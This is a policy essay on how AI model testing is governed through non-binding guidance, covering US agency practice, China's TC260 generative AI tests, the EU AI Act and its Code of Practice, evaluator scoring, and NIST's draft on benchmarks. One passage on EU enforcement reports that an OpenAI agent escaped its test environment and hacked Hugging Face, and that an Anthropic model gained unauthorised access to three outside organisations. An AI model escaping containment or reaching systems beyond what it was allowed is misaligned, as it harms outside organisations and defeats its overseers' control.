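The model leaves out three things. Regulators sometimes reject firms that followed the guidance, so only the extra chance of rejection from departing from it should count. As the banks feared, a firm that departs may also lose some goodwill, even if the regulator accepts the departure. And a small company should be more cautious than the formula suggests if a $60 million loss would bankrupt it.

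Strong pressure to follow guidance can also discourage better tests. Suppose a developer has a method that costs the same as the recommended one but finds more of a model's dangerous abilities. Using it saves no money and brings some risk of rejection, so a developer that needs approval will run the recommended test, even if everyone knows it is out of date. The developer could run both, but it would have to pay for the second test and might find something that delays the release.

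### Why officials stick to their own guidance

The chance of rejection depends on how willing officials are to accept another method. In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often intended to coerce firms through guidance while claiming it was not binding. Parrillo agrees that officials are sometimes inflexible, but found that they usually have reasons other than wanting to coerce firms.

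The most prominent reason agencies refuse exceptions to guidance is fairness to competitors. If an agency lets one company skip an expensive study, companies that paid for one will complain, and others will ask for the same exception. Officials may refuse the first request simply to avoid handling the later ones. Journalists and members of Congress may also suspect favouritism.

Granting exceptions also takes work. Staff have to study each proposal, and in many agencies it then needs approval from a senior official, who often has little time and knows less about the details than the staff do. The FDA's requirement for a supervisor's agreement may create this kind of bottleneck.

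A firm can usually appeal to a more senior official, but it may fear offending the reviewer who will handle its next application. Senior officials also have reasons to support their staff regardless of the merits. The difference between regulations and guidance is not intuitive to most non-lawyers, including many of the officials who apply both.

Parrillo's solution is "principled flexibility", which means that the agency explains each exception in writing, publishes the explanation and gives the same exception to similar firms from then on. Suppose an AI regulator let one developer replace ten full attempts at breaking into a network with a thousand tests of the individual steps. The regulator would publish its reasons, and the next developer could rely on them. This would answer the charge of favouritism, but it takes staff time, and developers may not want competitors to read about their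 methods.

Of the reasons officials refuse exceptions to guidance, the one that worries Parrillo most is their conviction that the guidance is right. He argues that an agency that wants to rule out other approaches for that reason should make a regulation, since that is what regulations are for.

His finding that bad faith is rare deserves some caution. A quarter of his interviewees were serving officials, 58 of the other 100 had once worked for an agency, and few people would admit to an interviewer that they had set out to evade the law. But the factors he describes are enough to explain much of the inflexibility without bad faith, and they suggest that replacing the officials would not remove it. The officials' motive hardly matters to a firm deciding whether to depart from guidance, since the chance of rejection is the same.

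### Whether agencies use guidance to avoid rulemaking

If agencies used guidance to escape scrutiny, we would expect them to issue more of it when scrutiny is most inconvenient. In *Strategic or Sincere*, Raso (2010) tested this by comparing the number of guidance documents with the number of regulations issued each year from 1996 to 2006 by the EPA, the FDA, OSHA, the IRS and the FCC.

Raso found that agencies used less guidance relative to regulations towards the end of a presidency, even though leaders who are about to leave office have little time to finish a regulation and so more reason to use guidance. The ratio peaked at 11.4 guidance documents per regulation in a president's third year and fell to 2.3 in the eighth. It was somewhat higher when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, at 9.4 compared with 7.0, but the difference was well within the range of chance.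 Agencies that faced more congressional hearings or more lawsuits used slightly less guidance.

Raso acknowledges that these tests are weak. The figures for the seventh and eighth years come only from Bill Clinton's presidency. Hearings are also a poor measure of hostility, because Congress may hold them in response to a controversial regulation.

Raso also counted important documents. A 2007 presidential order had made agencies list their "significant" guidance, defined almost the same way as significant regulations. In August 2008, fifteen departments and agencies had 723 such documents in effect. They had issued 9,338 significant regulations since 1993, or about thirteen for each guidance document. He concluded that agencies do not often use guidance to avoid rulemaking.

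The count omits the FDA, which relies on guidance more than most agencies, because no data were available. It also compares the guidance in effect at one moment with all the regulations issued over about fifteen years, so it misses any guidance that agencies had withdrawn by then. The agencies classified their own documents, although the White House could overrule them.

The exceptions are more relevant to AI than the average. The Department of Homeland Security had 67 significant guidance documents and 170 significant regulations, the highest ratio of guidance to regulations of any agency. Raso does not count this as evasion, because the department was created after the attacks of September 2001 and had no time for rulemaking. A new AI regulator would probably be in the same position and might make much of its policy through guidance. Even if it did not intend to avoid scrutiny, the public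 would have no more say than if it did.

*Policies that Bind* (Haeder and Yackee, 2020) presents survey results from a study of 41 FDA policies, 20 made as regulations through notice and comment and 21 as guidance. Haeder and Yackee call guidance the policy tool of choice in food and drug regulation, and mainly conclude that the subject needs more quantitative research. Studying both kinds of policy at one agency avoids confusing the effects of guidance with differences between agencies. But the FDA has unusually strong approval powers, so the results may not carry over to an AI regulator that lacks such powers.

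Yackee (2021), in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*, notes that neither scholars nor officials know how many guidance documents American agencies issue each year. Even without that figure, Raso's counts and Parrillo's interviews are compatible, because an agency may seldom choose guidance for its most important decisions and firms may still feel unable to ignore the guidance it does issue.

### China's tests for generative AI

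China has already put detailed AI test requirements in a document that was not itself a law. In July 2023, seven government bodies issued binding regulations on generative AI, known as the Interim Measures. Article 17 requires a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a technical document from the standards committee TC260 set a clear standard for that assessment. The document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), came out on 29 February 2024. It told companies to assess their services by its methods and submit a report when they filed with the authorities.

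The document lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and copyright infringement, so it is partly a tool of political censorship. But it also has a test for models that refuse too much, including on questions about China's political system and history.

On 25 April 2025 the Chinese authorities turned the document into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November. A commercial catalogue of Chinese standards lists it as "recommended". The standard kept the main test figures unchanged but moved most of them into an appendix marked "for Reference".

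| Test | 2024 technical document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions meant to reveal harmful content | Recommends a bank of at least 2,000 | Same size, in the reference appendix |
| Share of answers free of the 31 risks | At least 90%, on samples of at least 1,000 questions | 90% in the main text, sample size in the reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more | Same figures, in the reference appendix |
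| Questions the model should answer | Recommends a bank of at least 500; refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more | Same figures, in the reference appendix |
| Other methods with the same safety effect | Company must explain them and prove that they work | No such clause |

In the 2024 document, at least in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provisions with "should" are recommendations, and missing them does not affect the overall result. A company with only 1,500 questions in its main bank could apparently still report that it had fully met the requirements. The pass rates use "shall", so a company that missed one could not report full compliance.

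The clause on other methods resembles the FDA's offer to accept an alternative approach, but it was more restrictive. A company whose method was just as safe still had to mark the provision "does not conform", so its overall result could be "partially met" at best. TC260 did not say officials had to reject such a report, but few companies would want to submit one.

The cost of rejection helps explain why firms follow guidance they may legally ignore. Suppose a company could save $100,000 by using its own method instead of the recommended test, but a rejected filing would delay its launch at a cost of $5 million. Using its own method would be worthwhile only if the chance of rejection were under 2 percent. Most companies would therefore run the recommended test whatever its legal status.

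Moving the figures to a reference appendix may have changed little for a company about to file. The authorities say the 2025 standard also supports filing and registration. If officials expect to see the same tests in the report, the company has nearly the same reason to run them as before.

The pressure may be weaker once the service is running. The standard requires companies to arrange new internal assessments after important updates. But in a note on their translation, CSET's staff say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. A company that has filed is in a similar position to the pesticide maker after registration. Unless officials check its updates, it risks little by doing less than the standard requires.

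Even a company that runs every recommended test has a good deal of freedom, because it builds the question bank and the 2024 document does not set how difficult the questions must be. The same model might score 88 percent on one company's questions and 98 percent on another's. That difference matters because a sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly clear result. If 88 percent of a model's answers to the whole bank would be acceptable, it has only about a 3 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on the sample, compared with about 99 percent if the true figure is 92.

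### Regulation without the public process

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the final Chinese document, and TC260 had published a *Draft for Feedback* (2023) the previous October. In the United States, the main complaint about guidance is that it lets agencies regulate without even this much consultation.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that guidance is often as binding as regulation in practice, and that agencies frequently use it to change the law with little or no public input. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the number of federal guidance materials grew by 46 percent between autumn 2020 and summer 2022, to almost 110,000. That total is weak evidence of pressure on firms, since it counts an unneeded leaflet the same as a test that every drug company runs. Parrillo's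 interviews are better evidence for the charge, though he rejects the accusation of bad faith that often comes with it.

The usual reply is that firms want guidance. Yackee notes that businesses sometimes resent it as an extra layer of regulation and sometimes ask agencies for it. One of Parrillo's interviewees wanted the agency to say what was allowed and would then "devise a business model within that". Without guidance, officials would still have opinions about what counts as an adequate test, and a company might learn them only when its application failed. The manufacturers who petitioned the FDA in 1995 wanted to help write guidance rather than stop the agency from issuing it.

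Parrillo (2018) told Congress in *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process* that guidance makes an agency's thinking more transparent but can make government less transparent if it replaces notice and comment.

The firms' enthusiasm answers only part of the charge, because notice and comment is also meant for people outside those firms. Parrillo makes this point about guidance that favours industry, such as a promise that officials will treat a certain practice as acceptable. In theory, an agency can still be stricter in a particular case, but the people the law protects are rarely present to ask for that. A hospital that might suffer a cyberattack will not be present when a regulator accepts a developer's three attempts instead of ten. Parrillo therefore thinks agencies should usually seek these people's views when they write the guidance.

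Some critics want much stricter limits on guidance. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Calls on FDA to Reduce Reliance on Guidance Documents* (2017) proposed that any FDA draft should lapse if the agency did not finalise it within two years. At the pace the FDA reported in 2015, the average document from its device centre would have missed that deadline by about two months. The foundation also wanted the FDA to issue guidance only after finding that notice and comment was not feasible. For AI tests, that requirement would remove most of the speed that makes guidance attractive.

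Yackee proposes a smaller change. Agencies would take public comments on major guidance immediately after issuing it, so they could still act quickly. But firms under strong pressure would start to comply before anyone had pointed out a mistake. A drug company that had already begun a two-year study would get little benefit from a later correction. Late corrections would matter less for an AI test that officials revise every few months, because comments on one version could improve the next.

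## The EU AI Act: from a one-line duty to workshop reports

In the EU, developers of the most capable AI models have a binding legal duty to test them. Article 55 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, sets out this duty in one line. The developer, or "provider", of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The line does not define the state of the art or specify who should run the tests, although a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) mentions both internal and independent external testing.

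Officials, experts and companies have filled in some of the rest in a series of other texts, and most of these bind nobody.

| Text | Who writes it | Legal status | How it changes | Detail on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Parliament and Council | Binding | New legislation | One line |
| Implementing regulation of July 2026 | Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | Commission amends it through the same committee | How the Commission gets access for its own tests |
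| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance | AI Office organises a review | Principles for each stage, very few numbers |
| Guidelines of July 2025 | Commission | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | Commission revises them | Who has to test, not how |
| FAQs | Commission staff | Not binding | Staff edit a web page | A paraphrase of the duty |
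| Signatory taskforce | AI Office and companies that signed the Code | No legal force | Further discussion | Exchanges on applying the Code |
| Workshop reports | AI Office, after hearing invited experts | The Office's current views | A new report | Who should run outside tests |

Even a paraphrase can change the duty's meaning slightly. In an FAQ on its guidelines, the European Commission describes the duty as using "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". A company that ran a two-year-old protocol with the latest software might satisfy that description, but the Act, which the Court of Justice would follow, is more naturally read as requiring up-to-date protocols too.

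### Who has to test

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act and lets it update them when it sees a need. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, after a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May. They deal mainly with which models and companies the Act covers.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a large dataset takes roughly this much computation. The figure is only indicative, so the rules may exclude a model above it that can do only a narrow range of tasks, or cover a versatile model below it. The Act's own threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher.

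By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Its provider has to document it but normally has no duty under Article 55 to evaluate it. With 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the provider has to evaluate the model.

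A provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has reached, or will reach, the higher threshold. The provider may argue that the model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't safely postpone its tests while it waits for an answer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if that model is just as capable.

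Some companies that never sell access to a model may have to test it too. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service it provides to others.

None of this helps a provider decide how many attempts to make in a cyber test or how long to spend on prompts. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page refers providers to the Code of Practice for practical measures.

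### What the Code adds

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal paper from March 2025, explains that Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, including their later review. The Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must make sure that a code at least covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months, according to the experts' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

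A company that signs this chapter has to assess its models for several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Its tests have to draw out at least as much ability from a model as a likely attacker could. It also has to use qualified outside evaluators alongside its own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and could not find anyone suitable.

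For the invented cyber test, the Code would require the company to look for cyberattack ability and to match a capable attacker's work on prompts. The company would still choose the networks, the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring. It would also set the pass mark, because under the Code each company defines its own risk levels and justifies which ones it considers acceptable.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example of how much these choices matter. Sometimes a model refuses a task in a test of its abilities, and the evaluators can't tell whether it could have completed the task. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, fails in 30 and refuses in 30. It scores 40 percent if refusals count as failures, 57 percent if the evaluators leave them out, and 70 percent under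 OpenAI's method. Whether the model reaches a threshold of 50 percent would then depend on a choice that the Code leaves to the provider.

OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed the method. But Martino Lena argues that the next version of the Code should require companies to disclose such judgments in a standard form, so that the AI Office can compare them. She does not want the Office to dictate the judgments themselves, because she thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed safety standards. Her proposal would make a lenient choice easier to spot without making it unlawful.

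The companies that signed the Code also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. These discussions may clarify a vague measure faster than a formal revision could, though the taskforce can't amend the Code. People outside these companies have less opportunity to object than they would in a public consultation.

### Showing compliance is different from a presumption

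Under Article 55 as published in 2024, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties they cover. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that uses neither has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Many summaries of the Act overstate the Code's legal force. Martino Lena, for instance, writes that providers sign it to create "a presumption of compliance".

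Suppose three developers each run the invented cyber test with ten attempts per network, and the Commission suspects that ten are too few. The first developer follows a future harmonised standard that specifies ten attempts. The Commission has to start from the presumption that ten are enough and explain why they aren't.

The second developer has signed the Code, which doesn't specify a number of attempts. It can point to the Code's principles, but it still has to argue that ten attempts satisfy them. The third has not signed, so it also has to persuade the Commission that its overall approach is an adequate substitute. The Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act to fine any of the three.

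Signing the Code brings some advantages. The AI Office promised that for the first year, from August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that hasn't signed is expected to send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the Code, so even a company that rejected the Code may have to work through it in detail.

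Supporters of strict rules can also blur the distinction between the Act and the Code. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups called for full enforcement of both (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can check whether a signatory has kept its promises under the Code, but it has to base any fine on the Act.

### A scoring system for outside evaluators

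The Code requires companies to use outside evaluators who are independent and adequately qualified, but both terms are open to interpretation. An evaluator might know a great deal about cyberattacks but earn most of its income from the developer whose model it is testing. In 2026 the AI Office began working on a way to score evaluators on their independence and qualifications.

The Office announced a workshop on 12 June in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Applicants had nine days to respond. The Office selected 20 organisations for their experience evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part online on 15 July. At the workshop, the Office presented a proposal and answered questions. It published a written report on 21 October.

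The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page, which introduces the report, describes the aim as developing and communicating "(parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators". Evaluators should know the subject of the test, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but had some concerns and asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

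How a scoring system combines these qualities can decide who gets the work. Suppose that, on a made-up scale from 0 to 5, one evaluator scores 5 for skill and 1 for independence, and another scores 3 for both. If the Office averages the scores, they tie. If it requires at least 2 for each quality, the more skilled evaluator is excluded. Some would welcome this, since an evaluator that depends on the developer may be reluctant to report bad news. But a less skilled evaluator may miss a dangerous ability, however independent it is.

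Strict scoring could also reduce outside testing. Under the Code, a company that searches early and finds no adequately qualified evaluator can go ahead without an outside evaluation, although it has to account for the added uncertainty. If the Office raised the standard faster than evaluators could meet it, more companies could use this exception.

The report is among the least binding kinds of official text. The Office says it reflects current views, which may change as the field develops. A company would find it harder to hold the Commission to such a text than to formal guidelines, which the Commission needs good reasons to depart from. Evaluators don't have to seek a high score, and companies don't have to hire those who have one.

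Even so, the cost calculation from the previous section suggests that companies will take the scores seriously. Suppose a provider with annual sales of $20 billion can save $200,000 by hiring an evaluator that the Office would score poorly. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of sales, or $600 million. Hiring that evaluator is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of the maximum fine by more than about one in 3,000. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum over the choice of an evaluator, but if the fine were $6 million, an extra chance of about one in 30 would still cancel out the saving.

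The workshop gave the Office specialist advice quickly, but many of the people best placed to advise on scoring evaluators work for organisations that the Office might later score. They have an interest in criteria that their own organisations meet and new competitors don't. The FDA invites public comments on most of its major guidance, but the AI Office did not invite comments from the wider public before publishing its report.

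The proposal applies to evaluators that providers hire. The Office's June call excluded experts whom the Commission may appoint to test models on its behalf. A binding text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), covers those experts. It requires officials to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation has no points or cut-offs, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A binding text on independence can therefore leave as much to judgment as non-binding guidance.

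### Evaluators inside the company

On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to another workshop, planned for January 2027. This one is about "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as an employee. They can see internal models, talk to staff and read documents.

An embedded evaluator could catch problems that someone with a finished model and a two-week contract would miss. In the invented cyber test, the evaluator might discover that the company's engineers had better prompts than the ones they used for the official result. The evaluator might also see a model that the company uses internally but has not released. But after a year of working with the same colleagues, the evaluator may become less willing to criticise them.

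In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for this workshop, the Office mostly asks questions, including how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and how to settle disputes if they want to widen their investigation. It also asks on what grounds a company could delay a report or black out parts of it, and whether the evaluator should state that the missing parts affect the conclusions. The Office mentions rotating evaluators and "cooling-off periods", which would limit how soon someone could move between jobs that create a conflict of interest.

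The Office calls the criteria from its July workshop the "baseline", although it had published the report on them only 37 days earlier and had described its contents as open to change. The criteria have become the starting point for the next document without any formal decision to adopt them. Building on earlier work this way is sensible, but an evaluator that disagreed with the criteria in October may now have to argue against an established baseline.

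It is also still unclear who would grade embedded evaluators. The Office asks whether a regulator such as itself could. If companies or evaluators' own associations graded them, the scores would carry less official weight, and the Office would have less work.

### A study of one commitment in the Code

On 28 October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers responsibility for risk within a company. The study focuses on Measure 8.1, which requires companies to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For cyber risk, a board committee might oversee the work, the head of the product team own the risk, a separate risk team support and monitor that work, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement was working.

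Commitment 8 can affect a test's result, although the study does not cover how to run one. Under Measure 8.2, a company has to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team making a hundred attempts instead of ten needs about ten times as much computing power. If the product manager controls that budget, the team may be limited to ten.

The study interprets Commitment 8 the way lawyers interpret legislation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a list of priorities, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

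A company can now consult a non-binding study to understand a voluntary code that explains how to meet a binding duty. The study may save the company from guessing, especially if it has no compliance department experienced in EU law. But companies can easily come to treat a checklist published by the Commission as the minimum, although neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to follow it. Officials could also use it as a convenient list of questions.

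### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies with models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

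The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission was asking how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

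The Commission asked about access for outside evaluators, whom Article 55 does not mention. The Act's recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives, whereas the voluntary Code normally requires both. The question shows that the Commission cares about a practice companies know mainly from the Code, but not that it considers a company without outside evaluators to be in breach. Officials can ask about a practice to understand how a company assesses risk, and then accept a different one.

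Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, saw the requests from the companies' side. He concludes that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Act doesn't support so strict a reading, since a company that hasn't signed could in principle meet its duties under the Act while ignoring parts of the Code. If Mätzler is right, the Code has become the checklist for all providers, whether or not they have signed. This is only one lawyer's interpretation, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate his clients' duties.

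In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

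By mid-October, the Commission had sent requests to both companies. It had first judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

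The companies therefore still faced formal questions despite their voluntary documents. But we can infer little from this about how the Commission would treat a company that had followed every measure in the Code. The reports concern what the companies disclosed after serious incidents, and they do not show that the Commission found fault with any particular test.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which is based on a Bloomberg report. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

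The companies may have a defence, whatever the quality of their tests, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a court accepted the defence, the Commission could find it hard to penalise unsafe testing before a model's release, even if a code or workshop report clearly described safe practice.

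The Commission's powers could still put companies under heavy pressure to follow non-binding texts. Developers do not need approval to release a model, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A six-month delay under an interim order costs a company as much as one caused by a refused approval.

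### The binding rules

The implementing regulation that gives the Commission this power is also its main binding text on evaluations. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. It covers the Commission's own evaluations and the procedure for fines, but does not tell providers how to test their models.

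When the Commission wants to test a model, it must tell the provider what access it needs and by when. It may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the computers that run it, as well as any access the company's employees have. The provider must not let technical limits seriously hamper the evaluation. For example, if a company normally allows outsiders only a few requests a minute, it may have to lift that limit so that officials can send enough requests.

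The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep test questions secret, so the company can't train its next model on them. The leaks that spoiled SWE-bench Verified came from public code, but a company could learn just as much from a log of a private test.

With this access, the Commission can run its own cyber test without first publishing the networks, the number of attempts or the pass mark. That makes the test harder to game, but a company could also follow the Code, pass its own test and then do badly on the Commission's. The company would have at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission could fine it, and it could argue that the Commission's settings went beyond the state of the art.

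The Act as published in 2024 also gave the Commission two ways to make binding rules about providers' own tests. Under Article 56, it could set common rules for the duties in Article 55 if no code was ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission has accepted the Code as adequate, so it has not needed that power. Under Article 41, it could adopt "common specifications" if it had asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies had refused, missed the deadline or produced something unsuitable. A provider that followed them would get a presumption of conformity, as with a harmonised standard. The EU amended the Act in 2026, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows, so a company would need to check the amended text before relying on either provision.

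Binding rules of this kind can be made quickly. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for significant improvements to the draft implementing regulation in April, and the final version was in force four months later. The AI Office took slightly longer to get from its call for workshop participants to its report on evaluators. Neither period includes the time officials spent preparing the first proposal. Still, this weakens the argument that only non-binding texts can keep up, at least in the EU, where the Commission can adopt an implementing regulation without going back to Parliament.

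A regulation on test details would probably take longer than one on access and procedure, because companies would have more reason to contest each setting. The Commission would also have to amend it whenever models solved the tasks. If it managed each amendment in four months, a set of cyber tasks would lag the models by less than one doubling at the rate AISI estimated in February. The Commission has not tried this, and its published work on evaluators has so far covered who should run the tests and what access they need.

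## Publications of AI safety institutes

The European Commission's published work on evaluators is mostly about who should test AI models and what access they need. Government AI safety institutes write about how to run the tests, including how to choose tasks. These institutes usually don't enforce any law, so a developer that ignores their advice has not breached a legal requirement.

### Advice with no statute behind it

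The FDA writes guidance to explain duties that it enforces, so a generic drug company can learn from it what its own reviewer expects. NIST, which houses the US institute CAISSI, enforces no comparable duties. When it asked the public about the security of AI agents in January 2026, NIST (2026) cited its statutory functions, which include supporting measurement research, developing best practices and helping industry improve its products. Under these functions, NIST can publish a test but can't require anyone to run it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the institute's agreements with developers as voluntary, along with the standards it helps industry develop.

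A regulator that puts a specific number in guidance risks a court ruling that it should have made a regulation, as happened to the Department of Agriculture with its eight-foot fence requirement. An AI safety institute has no enforcement power, so it runs little risk of such a ruling and can publish advice it is not yet sure of. NIST asked readers of its draft on benchmark tests which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. A regulator would find it hard to fine a company for skipping a practice that the regulator itself had labelled as emerging.

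However, the public has fewer rights in NIST's process than in the FDA's. A regulation requires the FDA to follow set steps when it writes guidance. NIST took comments on its draft by email and said it did not plan to publish them, although it warned that they might be subject to disclosure. Some commenters posted their letters on their own websites.

### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

NIST published its draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends benchmarks for tasks that are structured and stable over time, with answers an evaluator can verify. They work less well when people take part in the task or when quality is a matter of opinion.

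An evaluator following the draft would first write down what the test should measure and how someone will use the result. The evaluator would then choose a benchmark and record whether it measures the ability directly or only a proxy for it. A quiz about computer security, for example, is a proxy for the ability to break into a network. A model could know all the answers and still fail to carry out an attack, or carry one out despite gaps in its knowledge.

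The evaluator then designs the protocol, balancing comparability between models, similarity to real use, and cost. NIST treats internet access as an especially important setting, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The evaluator also chooses the number of attempts per task. More attempts cost more but reduce uncertainty. After checking the test for bugs, the evaluator reports the results with a margin of error and claims only what the test supports. If a model answers 80 percent of 500 security questions correctly, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The evaluator could report that the model has considerable knowledge of security, but not whether it can attack a company.

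These practices make a score more trustworthy, whether high or low, but a regulator would still have to decide what score is too high.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The international network's paper in July still linked to the January draft. NIST has since changed its numbering, and its drafts from November are numbered in a new 2400 series. If AI 800-2 comes out under a new number, any contract or company policy that cites the old one will need updating.

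### Two objections to the draft

Researchers at Princeton University argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft focuses too much on average accuracy and too little on reliability. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next under identical conditions. Accuracy had risen steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only slightly.

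The difference matters a great deal in a test for dangerous abilities. Two models could each average 70 percent on ten hacking tasks in different ways. Model A always solves the same seven tasks and never solves the other three, while Model B has a 70 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt. A business might prefer Model A because it can learn which tasks not to give the model. But an attacker can retry, and after five attempts at each task, Model A has still solved only seven, while Model B has about a 98 percent chance of having solved all ten.

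A regulator that saw only the averages would treat the two models alike. To tell them apart, it would need the results for each task on each run. The draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items. It also discusses repeated attempts and lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers mainly want NIST to treat these practices as basic requirements of a good test instead of options. They are recommending their own method and call their findings preliminary, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts does not depend on their data.

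The second objection is about what to test for. Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried the draft on several language models, checking whether they steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chose what to measure. An evaluator could follow the rest of the draft carefully and never test for discrimination.

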